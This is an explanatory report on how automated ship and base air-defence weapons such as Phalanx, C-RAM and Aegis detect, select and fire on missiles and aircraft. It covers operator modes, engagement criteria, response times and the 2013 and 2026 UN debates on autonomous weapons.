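# Ships' guns, missiles and drones that track and fire on aircraft and missiles: how automatic they are and what their operators do

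## Which systems are meant, and what a human in the loop does

Some air-defence weapons, many of which protect ships, can find an aircraft or missile, follow it and open fire without a person approving the shot. An incoming missile may leave a crew a minute or so to react, and for decades navies have carried guns and missiles that can defend a ship by themselves in the last seconds. The best known is the US Navy's Phalanx. It is a close-in weapon system (CIWS), a short-range gun or missile mount that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles and aircraft. Phalanx is a radar-directed 20 mm Gatling gun that fires 3,000 or 4,500 shots a minute, according to *Phalanx Close-In Weapon System (CIWS)* (2024), a brochure from the gun's maker, General Dynamics. How much people decide depends on the weapon and on the mode its crew select.

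### The 2013 list

Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, was an independent expert reporting to the Human Rights Council. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, published in April 2013, Heyns (2013) asked states to declare moratoria on "lethal autonomous robotics", meaning robotic weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves once someone has switched them on. He believed that nobody had yet deployed a robot with full lethal autonomy. Paragraph 45 lists six systems, including Phalanx and several very different machines, that had some degree of autonomy and were "currently in use", although two were prototypes.

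The listed systems can be sorted by whether their builders meant them to fire on aircraft or missiles. Phalanx was clearly built for this. The US Counter Rocket, Artillery and Mortar system (C-RAM) is closely related and also shoots at things in flight, but its targets are rockets, shells and mortar rounds. Israel's Harpy attacks radar transmitters. It is a loitering munition, a one-way drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and dives into it.

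Britain's Taranis was a prototype pilotless combat jet. Heyns wrote that it could search for and locate enemies by itself but could engage them only when mission command authorised it, and that it could defend itself against enemy aircraft. The American X-47B was a fighter-sized demonstrator for taking off from and landing on aircraft carriers, and Heyns mentions no weapon in his entry for it. The remaining entry, which people often leave out when they repeat the list, is a Samsung guard robot on the border between the two Koreas. It detected targets with infrared sensors. Human operators ran it, though it had an "automatic mode".

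One of the six systems, Phalanx, was certainly an anti-aircraft and anti-missile weapon, and it was also the most widely used. Heyns placed it on "Aegis-class cruisers", but Defense Daily's *Navy's Phalanx Cited In U.N. Report Critical Of Autonomous Targeting* put it on most of the Navy's surface combatants. The article also presented Phalanx as a weapon for which the UN report urged greater scrutiny. That goes further than paragraph 45 of the report, where Heyns describes the gun in one sentence without judging it.

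### One missile, step by step

Suppose that a missile skims the sea towards a ship at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, and comes over the radar horizon 24 kilometres away. The crew have 80 seconds before it hits. If the ship's last gun can reach only the final three kilometres, that gun has ten. (These are round numbers for illustration. A faster missile shortens both times.)

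Everything the ship does in those 80 seconds belongs to the engagement sequence: detect, track, identify, decide, fire, assess. Before it begins, people have usually switched the weapon on, picked its mode and entered its engagement criteria, the preset limits of speed, course, range, sector and identity that determine what it may fire on without further approval. Aurel Sari, an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, writes of weapons in general in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that even when a weapon picks its own targets, people choose the criteria for a category of target, build the profile that the sensors must match and set how close the match must be.

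*Detect.* The radar picks out an echo from the clutter of waves and birds. No one needs to act at this moment, but someone has already decided which directions the radar should search and whether it should transmit at all, since transmitting can give away the ship's position.

To track a target, a computer joins successive echoes into a path with a speed and a heading. An operator can discard a track that looks false, or tell the system to concentrate on one that looks dangerous.

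*Identify.* The crew need to know what the object is and whose it is. Identification friend or foe (IFF) helps with this. The ship's equipment sends a coded radio challenge, and a transponder aboard a friendly aircraft replies with the right code. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because a friendly jet with a broken transponder won't reply either. A person can add information that IFF doesn't provide, such as a flight plan, a voice call or the knowledge that the ship's own helicopter is due back.

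*Decide.* A person or a preset rule determines whether to attack and with which weapon. People decide under the rules of engagement, which are orders from a government or command setting out when its forces may use force, against what, and on whose authority. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires people who authorise, direct or operate an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to follow these rules, along with the law of war and the weapon's safety rules. A computer applies only the parts of the rules of engagement that someone has been able to turn into engagement criteria.

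At the firing stage, a person can press the button, refuse to press it, or stop a burst of gunfire that has already begun. A guided missile may be impossible to call back after launch.

*Assess.* The radar shows whether the target has broken up, turned away or kept coming. An operator may order more fire or shift to the next target.

General Dynamics calls Phalanx the only CIWS in service capable of "completely autonomous" searching, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment. These steps closely match the engagement sequence, except that "evaluation" replaces identifying and deciding, the steps where a person's knowledge of the situation matters most.

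### In, on and out of the loop

With a person **in the loop**, the weapon cannot fire on a missile until someone approves that engagement, even if the computer has done all the searching, tracking and sorting. UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots* reported that Heyns used the phrase for the armed drones of the time, because a human made the decision to use lethal force.

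In an automatic mode, a weapon fires on any target that meets preset criteria, without further approval. The mode is supervised, with a person **on the loop**, if an operator watches and can stop the weapon from firing. **Out of the loop** means that the weapon selects and attacks the target with nobody able to intervene in time.

The same gun and the same missile can fit all three descriptions, and the border between the last two depends on how much time the operator has to intervene. Heyns argued that a supervisor's power to override may be of little use if the machine decides in nanoseconds and the supervisor cannot get at the information behind the decision, in which case people are in fact out of the loop. In the example, the operator would have to notice a mistake, believe it and act on it within ten seconds. That is possible if the operator already had a reason for doubt, such as a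 friendly helicopter in that sector, but much less likely if the first sign of trouble is the sound of the gun. Much of the useful supervision therefore takes place earlier, when the crew decide whether to leave the automatic mode on.

An operator can be in the loop without exercising much judgement. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States distinguished control over a weapon from judgement about the use of force. It said that an operator who presses a button by reflex to approve whatever the system recommends exercises "little, if any, judgment", even though nothing can happen without that press. It also argued that less human involvement may be better for Phalanx and two larger missile-defence systems, Aegis and Patriot, because they can strike incoming projectiles faster and more accurately than a gunner working by hand. Automating the basic tasks, it added, may give operators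 time to understand the wider situation. The point about speed is hard to dispute when a missile is ten seconds away, but the submission includes no data on whether operators use the freed time to think.

The US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) equates "human in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. These include some "fire and forget" missiles. A pilot who selects an enemy aircraft and launches an AIM-120, a US radar-guided missile that guides itself in the last part of its flight, is therefore in the loop, even though the pilot does not guide it all the way to the target.

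The label therefore describes how a weapon is used as much as the weapon itself. The United States (2020) gave the example of a missile that can recognise tanks. The missile is semi-autonomous if an operator identifies one tank and fires at it, but it can count as autonomous if the operator sends it to loiter over an area and find a tank itself. Similarly, an air defence officer may approve fire on one particular track, or may switch on a mode that will fire on anything fast and inbound.

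### Automatic or autonomous

Heyns also distinguished *automatic* systems, such as household appliances, which work in a structured and predictable environment, from *autonomous* ones. Autonomous systems can function in an open environment, under unstructured and changing conditions, so their actions may ultimately be unpredictable. Heyns added that "autonomous" does not imply anything like free will or moral agency.

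Phalanx shows how hard the distinction is to apply. Its computer seems automatic because it compares radar measurements with limits that people set beforehand, but its surroundings resemble the open environment of Heyns's other category. The sea around a warship in battle may hold friendly helicopters, airliners, decoys and other ships' missiles, and nobody has arranged them in advance. Since Heyns's test concerns the environment, the same gun might count as automatic in mid-ocean and autonomous in a crowded strait. Heyns describes Phalanx as a system that "automatically detects, tracks and engages" threats and writes that full lethal autonomy had not yet arrived, yet the definition a few paragraphs earlier (select and engage without further intervention) seems to fit the gun well.

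The United States accepts that consequence. Its military defines an autonomous weapon system in nearly the same words, includes systems that an operator supervises and can override, and told the UN that it wrote the definition to describe weapons like Phalanx and Aegis. It rejects any test based on how sophisticated the machine's reasoning is, arguing that the law concerns what people use a weapon to do. British doctrine on unmanned aircraft has required an autonomous system to understand "higher level intent and direction", which no gun mount comes close to doing. Usage also varies within Washington. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes lethal autonomous weapons as "not yet in widespread development", which is hard to reconcile with a category that includes a gun in service for decades.

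Diplomats have since come closer to the American reading. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on a description of a lethal autonomous weapon system. According to Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the term covers one or more weapons and the technology working with them, if together they can identify a target, select it and attack it with fatal results "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Before the adoption, the chair put the group's understanding of the text on record. According to a United Nations transcript made by speech recognition, the chair said that the test is what a system can do, and that the group had declined to make it depend on a system's purpose or primary function. A system fits the description if people have set only a class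 of targets and the machine determines which objects in that class to attack, but not if people have themselves determined the specific target or group.

In the debate three days earlier, which the United Nations (2026) also transcribed, Norway illustrated the difference by contrasting a specific group, "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road", with a trait, such as being an enemy vehicle. By that standard, criteria such as "fast, low and closing" describe a class, and Phalanx in its automatic mode would appear to qualify. The chair's test is what a weapon can do, and General Dynamics lists aircraft and helicopters among the gun's targets, so the objection that shooting down a missile kills nobody does not seem to rule Phalanx out.

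Sari's legal analysis distinguishes between approving a class of target and identifying a specific one. Deciding that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish that the object a sensor has just found is a launcher "rather than an ice-cream van". Similarly, a crew that sets engagement criteria has not yet determined whether a particular radar echo is a missile or a friendly jet on a similar course. In automatic mode, the system determines this at the time by comparing measurements with limits.

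The agreed description is not yet binding. The treaty's review conference in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate a new agreement, because of American and Russian opposition, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Some campaigners would draw the line elsewhere. Verity Coyle, who favours new law on autonomous weapons, answered "If it is targeting humans, yes" when asked about the Royal Navy's Phalanx, the UK Defence Journal reported. On that view, whether the target has people aboard matters more than how automatic the gun is.

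### What the evidence can establish

Heyns's footnotes show how weak the sources on these weapons can be. They cite a page on a general-interest website for Phalanx, a site about Israeli weapons for Harpy, and the manufacturers for Taranis and X-47B. Better sources exist, but each kind has a gap.

Manuals describe what a weapon can do in each mode and which controls the operator has, but not which mode a crew had selected at a given time. Programme records show what a government ordered and paid for, though the finished system often does less than was planned early on. Official rules set out what commanders must do, which is weak evidence of what they did.

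Test firings show that a weapon can hit a target, but the crew know the target is coming and the airspace has been cleared of everything else, so they have almost nothing to identify. Combat is more confusing, but reports of it come mostly from the side that fired, which has reasons to publicise its successes and keep its settings secret. Accident investigators have much more detailed evidence, including recorded data and sworn testimony about who saw what and when. Because they investigate only after a failure, their reports can show how an engagement went wrong but not how often engagements go wrong. Experiments can measure how often operators accept a machine's bad advice, though usually in a simulator, where the operators face no real threat.

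## What the manuals show about Phalanx

US Navy training manuals and fact files describe Phalanx in enough detail to follow an engagement from the first radar echo to the end of firing. *Close-In Weapon System Radar* is part of a course that the Navy centre NETPDTC (2003) publishes for fire controlmen, the sailors who look after a ship's weapon-control equipment. The original edition dates from October 2000 and the revision from April 2003. The text explains the gun's modes and controls but not the distances at which it acts. The fullest public account of those distances is a 2009 article on NavWeaps, a reference website on naval weapons. The article is unofficial, though its author describes being aboard a destroyer for gunnery practice in 1967.

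### From search to kill

Phalanx carries its radars, computer and gun on a single mount. The ship must provide a clear circle of deck 5.5 metres across, electricity, seawater for cooling and a signal giving the ship's heading. Data from the ship's other sensors is optional. This independence helps if other equipment fails, but it also means the computer may have only the measurements from two small radars.

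The upper antenna searches for targets. It turns 90 times a minute, according to NavWeaps, so it scans each direction every two-thirds of a second. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 200 metres in that time. The radar picks up an incoming missile at 10 nautical miles (18.5 km). The software then starts a track, checks it against its threat criteria and gives it a priority.

At about five miles the lower antenna, which is the tracking radar, locks on to one target and follows it closely, measuring its direction and closing speed. General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems' *20mm M61A1 Gatling Gun* gives the mount's power demand as 18 kilowatts while searching and 70 while tracking. Electric motors can swing the gun through 115 degrees in a second.

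The gun opens fire at about two miles, or at whatever range the software calculates to be best. Against missiles and aircraft it fires 4,500 rounds a minute, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021). The bullets contain no explosive. Each has a core of tungsten or depleted uranium inside a plastic sleeve. A hit on a missile either sets off the warhead or tears the skin, after which the rush of air can pull the airframe apart.

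Phalanx was unusual because its tracking radar follows its own outgoing bullets as well as the target. The computer compares the two paths and moves the gun to bring the stream of bullets onto the missile, repeating the correction for as long as the gun fires. Engineers call this closed-loop spotting. An ordinary gun computer, by contrast, predicts where the target will be and points the barrel there. If wind, a worn barrel or a slight misalignment makes the aim wrong, every bullet misses in the same way until somebody notices.

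NavWeaps adds that the third bullet out of the barrel is usually on target. This is almost certainly due to good initial aim rather than closed-loop spotting, because at 75 rounds a second the third bullet leaves less than three hundredths of a second after the first, which by then has travelled only about 30 metres. The correction from closed-loop spotting starts to matter about a second later, once the radar has detected the first bullets passing near the missile.

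The computer counts a target as killed if it vanishes from the radar, or if its speed and direction change abruptly as the airframe breaks up. The gun then turns to the next target or stops, and the system keeps searching. The software can handle up to six threats at a time, but the gun can fire at only one.

### What the gun may fire on

NavWeaps describes three criteria a target must meet before Phalanx engages it. The target must be getting closer, so the computer discards anything outbound. It must also be able to hit the ship, which the computer determines from its heading and speed. A target that is not heading for the ship still qualifies if it could turn and reach it. Finally, the target's speed must be between a minimum and a maximum, both of which the operator can adjust.

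These sources don't give the speed limits. Older fact sheets in FAS's *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)* and GulfLINK's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System* list even the gun's range as "Classified". Software and mechanical stops also limit the directions in which the gun can fire, to keep it from hitting its own ship. They don't protect a ship alongside, and a bullet fired at a high angle can travel 5.5 km.

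None of the three criteria concerns identity. The mount cannot recognise the IFF reply from a friendly aircraft's transponder. A friendly jet returning low and fast may look much like a missile to the computer, because it is inbound, able to hit the ship and quite possibly within the speed limits.

An operator can raise the minimum target speed. A jet about to land on a carrier flies at roughly 70 metres a second, so with a minimum of 150, Phalanx would ignore the jet but still engage a missile at 300. It would also ignore a slow attack drone, and could still fire on a friendly jet passing at 250. Adjusting the speeds therefore trades the risk of firing on a friendly aircraft against the risk of ignoring an attack.

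The rest of the protection has to come from people who know what is flying nearby. FAS's *Division Officer Training*, a text for junior naval officers, lists reporting low-flying aircraft to the weapon stations concerned as one of a radar operator's duties. Such a report can identify an aircraft, which the gun's own radars cannot do, but it helps only if it arrives in time and somebody at the weapon station can act on it.

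### Panels, modes and the override

Phalanx has two control panels. *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, another Navy training text, lists them as the Remote Control Panel, Mk 340, and the Local Control Panel, Mk 339. The remote panel is in the combat information center, the room from which officers direct the ship's sensors and weapons. The local panel is near the gun, where sailors use it to check the system.

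*Close-In Weapon System Radar* also describes an automatic and a manual mode for the gun in anti-air warfare. In automatic mode, the computer program does everything from search to kill by itself, including identifying the threatening target. In manual mode, the computer still searches for, tracks and evaluates targets. When it classes a target as a threat, it shows the operator a "recommend fire" indication, and the operator fires the gun.

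"Manual" is a slightly misleading name, since nobody points the gun by hand. The operator must consent before the gun fires, but the computer selects the target, and an operator who sees only the computer's indication has little reason to refuse.

In automatic mode the operator still has an override, which the manual describes in a single sentence as allowing the operator to "disengage a target, if necessary". An attentive operator at the panel is therefore on the loop. The override cannot stop bullets already fired, and if the operator takes two seconds to notice a mistake and react, the gun will have fired 150 rounds.

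Phalanx also has a stand-by mode, in which the equipment has power but the gun will not engage. Operators therefore have to select the right mode before a missile appears. NavWeaps' account of an engagement begins with Phalanx already switched on and in automatic mode, with a full magazine and ammunition fed to the gun.

Who chooses the mode depends on the ship's organisation. The U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for the contents of combat-system manuals, requires a volume on what the system can and cannot do in manual, semiautomatic and automatic operation. The volume is meant to help in the "development of ship doctrine", the standing instructions on how a particular ship will use its weapons, including which mode to choose.

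The 1987 investigation into an Iraqi missile attack on the frigate USS Stark, released by the U.S. Navy (2018), is a rare record of how a real ship assigned these jobs. The tactical action officer, whom the captain had appointed in writing, was running the watch in the combat information center. A fire control technician was assigned to operate both Phalanx and one of the ship's fire-control radars, so watching the gun was only part of that sailor's job.

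On some later ships, the crew may set the gun's mode somewhere other than its own panel. FAS describes an upgrade, Baseline 2C, that lets Phalanx work with a ship's other weapons. The ship's command system then controls the gun's sensors, modes and doctrine. The crew enters its choices as settings in that system, so the operator at the Phalanx panel may be supervising a mode that someone else selected.

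### The time budget

How much a person can do depends mostly on when the radar first detects the missile. Radio waves bend slightly around the Earth, and a common approximation that allows for this puts the radar horizon at 4.12 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂) km, where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the heights of the radar and the target in metres. For a radar 15 metres up and a missile 5 metres above the waves, the horizon is about 25 km.

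The table follows two missiles over that distance, one flying at 300 metres a second and the other at 850, about two and a half times the speed of sound. The ranges for detection, lock-on and opening fire come from NavWeaps and are assumed to be in nautical miles. The last row uses the site's figure of 1,490 metres for the effective range of one common type of round.

| Missile's distance from the ship | Time left at 300 m/s | Time left at 850 m/s |
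|---|---|---|
| 25 km: crosses the radar horizon | 84 s | 30 s |
| 18.5 km: search radar picks it up | 62 s | 22 s |
| 9.3 km: tracking radar locks on | 31 s | 11 s |
| 3.7 km: gun can open fire | 12 s | 4.4 s |
| 1.5 km: effective range | 5 s | 1.8 s |

The slower missile takes 49 seconds to get from where it is detected to where the gun opens fire, and the faster one takes 17 seconds. The longer time agrees well with the Navy training manual, which gives the time between detecting an anti-ship missile and engaging it as "less than a minute".

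Bullets leave the barrel at 1,113 metres a second, so even without air resistance they take 1.35 seconds to travel 1.5 km. To hit the missile at that distance, the gun must start firing when the slower missile is still 1.9 km away, or the faster one 2.6 km away. This is presumably why the gun opens fire from well beyond its effective range. If it waited until the faster missile was at 1.5 km, the first bullets would meet it about 850 metres from the ship, one second before impact.

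These numbers can be used to estimate how long an operator in manual mode has to approve a shot without losing any of the effective range. The manual says that "recommend fire" appears once the computer has identified a threat, but it does not give a distance. If it appears when the missile is 3.7 km away, the operator has six seconds with the slower missile and 1.2 seconds with the faster one. If it appears as early as lock-on, at 9.3 km, the operator has about 25 seconds with the slower missile and 8 with the faster one.

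In six seconds, a person can press a button and perhaps remember that the helicopter is due back. A person expecting a light to come on can react to it in about a quarter of a second, so even 1.2 seconds is long enough to press the button, but only as a reflex. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article from the Navy's Dahlgren weapons laboratory, describes the guns as created for "automated responses that exceed human reaction times". A person can, however, react in time to most of these missiles, but often cannot find out anything new first. Calling an unknown aircraft by radio and waiting for an answer could easily use up the 49 seconds.

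Ammunition is a second limit. The gun uses 375 of the 1,550 rounds in its magazine in five seconds of continuous fire, and about 130 in 1.8 seconds. A full magazine lasts 21 seconds at the highest rate, which Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* calls enough for several engagements. If each missile takes 375 rounds, a full magazine is enough for four, fewer than the six threats the software can handle. Reloading the earliest version by hand took 10 to 30 minutes, so crews could not count on reloading during an attack.

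Shorter bursts save rounds, and FAS lists settings of 60 rounds, 100 rounds or continuous fire. But 60 rounds at the full rate last only 0.8 seconds. If the slower missile is 1.5 km away when the gun fires, the first bullet takes just over a second to reach it. The burst ends before the radar can compare the bullet and missile when they are close together, so that correction can help only the next burst. Someone also has to choose the burst length in advance.

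A second missile may also leave less time than the table shows. If it comes from the opposite side of the ship, the gun must swing through 180 degrees, which takes about 1.6 seconds. That is about a third of the final five seconds against the slower missile, and nearly all of the time left at 1.5 km against the faster one.

Inside the window, an operator can approve, refuse or stop a shot, but only on information that somebody already has. Before the missile crosses the horizon, the crew need to have set the speed limits and the mode, found out where friendly aircraft are, and put someone at the panel.

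### Block 1B: more targets and a larger part for the operator

The Navy calls major versions of Phalanx "Blocks". The gun first went to sea in 1980 as Block 0. Block 1, from 1988, let the radar detect missiles diving from higher up, and Block 1A added a better computer for following targets that manoeuvre. Block 1B, first installed on a ship in 1999, changed the operator's role much more than the earlier versions did. It has an infrared camera on the side of the mount and a video tracker that can follow an object in the picture by day or night.

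The camera lets Phalanx engage small boats, helicopters and slow or hovering aircraft, which earlier versions handled poorly. The U.S. Navy added drones to the list in its 2021 fact file, which gives a lower rate of fire, 3,000 rounds a minute, for what the Navy calls asymmetric threats.

An earlier U.S. Navy fact file, archived in 2004, says Phalanx "automatically detects, tracks and engages" missiles and aircraft, but that Block 1B has a "man-in-the-loop system" for use against boats, helicopters, small aircraft and surface mines. *Last line of defense*, a page from RTX, which owns the manufacturer, Raytheon, says the new control stations let operators follow and identify targets by eye before an engagement.

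A newer version of an automatic gun gave its operator more to do, partly because there was more time to do it. A helicopter approaching at 50 metres a second takes 74 seconds to cover the last 3.7 km, so the operator can look at the picture, ask a colleague about it and look again. The operator also has more need to look, because a fishing boat and an attacking speedboat may differ very little in speed and heading.

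The camera also helps against missiles by giving the computer a more precise direction, but the firing sequence remains automatic. A single Block 1B mount may therefore have a person in the loop for a speedboat and on the loop for a missile a minute later. Drones fall between these two cases. A propeller-driven drone flying at 50 metres a second leaves time for someone to study the picture, but a jet-powered one at 200 metres a second could resemble a slow missile on radar. The fact files do not give the speed at which the operator's part ends.

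### C-RAM: the same gun on land

The first units of C-RAM, the US Army's version of Phalanx for defending bases, reached Iraq in the summer of 2005. The gun is a Block 1B mount on a trailer, with its own generator and a control station. The name C-RAM is used for both the gun and the wider network around it, and the gun alone is also called Centurion.

Phalanx can find its own targets on a ship, but on land it has help from other radars, including the Firefinder, which detects incoming rounds and traces them back to where they were fired. According to Defense Industry Daily, the network's software, adapted from the Army's short-range air-defence system, uses this data to predict each round's path, rank the targets, sound alarms to warn soldiers and direct the gun to the area it should search.

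The operators' role is less clear, and the sources do not establish whether a soldier must approve each engagement. NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx* says the C-RAM system turns on strobe lights and itself authorises the gun to open fire. RTX says that on land the infrared sensor helps to identify and confirm incoming threats, which suggests that someone looks at the picture. Both could be true if soldiers check that the sky is clear of friendly aircraft and then leave the gun free to fire, but neither source describes such a procedure.

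Time is short here as well. A mortar round fired at 45 degrees from three kilometres away stays in the air for about 25 seconds, ignoring air resistance, and the radars need part of that time to detect the round and work out its path. Identification is easier than at sea in one respect, since an object falling steeply towards a base is very unlikely to be a friendly aircraft. The difficulty is to avoid hitting helicopters and aeroplanes in the line of fire.

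The Navy's solid bullets fall into the sea if they miss, but over a base or a town they would come down on people. The Army's C-RAM instead fires explosive rounds that destroy themselves when their tracer burns out. An operator with a few seconds to act could not work out where thousands of bullets would land, so the designers chose ammunition that makes this unnecessary.

It is harder to say how well the land gun works. A Raytheon spokesman told Navy Times that C-RAM had defeated 105 attacks, according to NavWeaps, but a success rate can't be calculated without the number it failed to stop. In 2020 Taiwan dropped a plan to buy three of the guns after the Pentagon told it that no evaluation test data existed for them, according to Defense Industry Daily. Taiwan also wanted to protect whole airfields, but the gun can defend only a small area around itself.

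### How often the gun is in automatic mode

The training texts don't show how long ships keep the gun in automatic mode. A destroyer might keep it there for weeks in a dangerous strait, or only for the minutes after a warning. The texts also don't show how often crews change the speed limits and the burst length, which they may leave alone or change several times a day.

The fire controlmen's manual wrongly calls the infrared sensor "a special radar". The sensor is a camera that detects heat and sends out no signal. The manual also predates much of the equipment now at sea. The Navy planned to have only Block 1B mounts by 2015 and to give them all improved radars by 2019. The official fact files are more recent, but they contain only about a page of description and almost nothing about operators.

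Three days after the attack on the Stark in May 1987, the ship's captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that the crew normally kept Phalanx in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile (Los Angeles Times, *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*). His reason fits the engagement criteria closely, since Phalanx ignores IFF and so cannot distinguish a neutral aircraft from an attacker on a similar path. His account covers only one ship, almost forty years ago, in an area full of other countries' aircraft, and crews today may work quite differently.

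The evidence conflicts even for that ship. Brindel said that the crew were switching the gun from manual to automatic when the first missile hit. The U.S. Navy investigators found that Phalanx had been in stand-by throughout the attack and that nobody had even switched it to manual.

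## What the manuals show about ship-wide missile defences

Phalanx defends a ship with one gun and two small radars. Aegis, the combat system of the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers, connects a much larger radar to most of the weapons aboard, including missiles that can reach aircraft more than 100 kilometres away. Many aircraft within that distance have nothing to do with the ship, so a few limits on speed and heading would be far too crude for choosing targets. Aegis crews write their own, more detailed criteria and can change them between deployments.

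### From radar to missile

*Fire Control Systems*, a Navy training text from before 2000, divides Aegis into nine elements, three of which carry out most of an engagement. The SPY-1 radar steers its beams electronically instead of turning an antenna, so it can search in every direction while following more than 100 targets. A computer system called Command and Decision combines the radar's tracks with data from other sensors and compares them with the crew's rules. If a person orders an engagement or a rule triggers one, the Weapons Control System calculates whether a missile can reach the target, schedules the launch and fires.

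The ship helps guide the SM-2, a common version of the Navy's Standard Missile, after launch. The ship's radar sends steering corrections during the flight. Near the end, a separate director on the ship points a radar beam at the target, and the missile homes on the reflection.

The training text calls Aegis the Navy's first system "capable of a fully automatic reaction to intense air warfare". NAVSEA, the command that buys and maintains the Navy's ships, says the process takes seconds but that operators select the weapon. Both descriptions can be right, because the crew choose how much of the process to automate.

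### Doctrine statements

The crew make that choice through doctrine statements, which on an Aegis ship are if-then rules that a computer carries out. In most military writing, "doctrine" means principles for people to follow. The training text defines doctrine statements as "automatic actions for targets meeting specific conditions". Besides firing, a statement can give a track an identity or flag it for an operator's attention. One statement's result can also trigger another, so a track that one rule has labelled hostile may then meet the conditions of a rule that fires on hostile tracks.

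The U.S. Department of Defense specification for combat-system manuals also describes people entering doctrine by hand to "adjust and select" the system's automated reactions. None of these texts includes an actual doctrine statement, presumably because an enemy who knew the limits could fly just outside them.

Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) gives the fullest public account of how crews use the rules. Scharre, who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, visited the Aegis training centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, and interviewed its commander, Captain Pete Galluch. According to Galluch, a board of the ship's officers and senior sailors starts writing doctrine months before a deployment, using intelligence about the region and the threats they expect there. The ship's captain approves it. A destroyer bound for the Persian Gulf may therefore carry different rules from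 one bound for the western Pacific.

Crews group doctrine statements into packages. They use non-saturation doctrine when people can examine each threat carefully. Saturation doctrine is for an attack with more missiles than the operators can handle, and the captain can activate a whole package with one button. Only the captain, or the tactical action officer on watch with the captain's written authority, may activate weapons doctrine.

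Galluch said he was comfortable spending months in the Gulf with no doctrine active, as long as it was tested and ready. Although this is one captain's practice, described some years ago, it suggests that crews prepared for automatic firing but normally kept it off.

### Four settings and a key

Scharre describes four Aegis settings for engaging a track. In Manual, people carry out the engagement themselves. In Semi-Auto, the computer prepares part of the firing solution, the calculations a missile needs to reach its target. Auto SM automates more of the preparation, but a person must still act before the missile launches. In Auto-Special, Aegis fires on any track that meets the rule's conditions, and a person can only step in to stop it.

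Manual, Semi-Auto and Auto SM therefore all keep a person in the loop, despite the "Auto" in two of the names. Auto-Special is automatic, with a person on the loop. Each rule has its own setting, so a crew can use Auto SM against aircraft and Auto-Special against cruise missiles at the same time.

P. W. Singer's Brookings article *In the Loop* gives a different list of four settings. In his "Automatic Special", people set priorities, such as bombers before fighters, and the computer decides how to carry them out. That is hard to reconcile with the setting of nearly the same name in Scharre's *Army of None*. Scharre's account deserves more weight because he watched sailors use each setting, with their training commander there to explain it.

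All four settings are subject to a physical control, the Fire Inhibit Switch. None of the ship's weapons can fire unless a key is in the switch and turned to the right, which changes a light from red to green. While the light is red, no firing voltage can reach the weapons, whatever command the software sends. When crews arrive in a region, they test their rules by activating the doctrine with the switch on red and checking whether any local traffic would have triggered it.

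Scharre watched a crew in the simulator fire once in each setting. The manual shot took well under a minute, and Semi-Auto cut the time by more than half. For the Auto-Special shot, the crew activated the rule but left the key on red until Galluch gave the order. The missiles launched a few seconds after the tactical action officer turned the key, and the officer immediately turned it back. In a final run, the crew let Auto-Special fire a simulated missile, then pressed a button to destroy it in flight.

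In that demonstration, a person used a key to permit a shot that the software was set to take automatically. But the key releases the weapons in general, not against a particular target. While it is on green, the system can fire on anything that meets the conditions of any active Auto-Special rule. In the kind of mass attack for which crews write saturation doctrine, they would presumably have to leave the key on green, because turning it for each missile would bring back the delay that Auto-Special removes. The demonstration also involved one track at a time and a crew who knew what was coming, so it is good evidence of what the Navy teaches but much weaker evidence of what crews do under attack.

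This example applies these times to a missile that flies at 300 metres a second and crosses the horizon 25 km from the ship. It assumes that a manual shot takes 60 seconds, a Semi-Auto shot 30 seconds and an Auto-Special shot 5 seconds, and that the ship's interceptor averages 900 metres a second.

| Setting | Missile's distance when the ship fires | Distance at which they meet | Time left if the interceptor misses |
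|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 7 km | 5 km | 17 s |
| Semi-Auto | 16 km | 12 km | 40 s |
| Auto-Special | 23.5 km | 18 km | 59 s |

All three settings give the ship time for at least one shot at this missile. Automation mainly adds time for a second or third. A missile flying at 850 metres a second would arrive in 30 seconds, before the crew could prepare a manual shot, which takes one minute.

Galluch argued for automation more because of the number of things a crew must handle at once than because of speed. He told Scharre that manual control "works well if it's one or two missiles or threats". But a watch has only ten or twelve people. They may also be directing fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting off patrol boats, and they can miss a missile that comes in from another angle.

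### One rule and three tracks

This invented example shows what a crew approve when they activate a statement. Suppose the statement sets Aegis to fire under Auto-Special on any track that meets all five conditions in the table. Three tracks then appear: a missile, an airliner at cruising height, and a friendly fighter returning to its carrier with a broken transponder.

| Condition | Missile | Airliner | Returning fighter |
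|---|---|---|---|
| Faster than 250 m/s | Yes (300) | No (230) | Yes (280) |
| Lower than 1,000 m | Yes (5 m) | No (10,000 m) | Yes (200 m) |
| Course passes within 2 km of the ship | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Approaching from the east | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No reply to military IFF | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Aegis fires | Aegis does not fire | Aegis fires |

The rule gives the correct result for the missile and the airliner, but it makes the system attack the fighter. If the fighter's transponder had been working, the fighter would not have met the last condition and the system would not have attacked it.

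The airliner also meets that condition, because its civilian transponder answers air traffic control but cannot give the coded military reply. In this example, only the limits on speed and height protect the passengers.

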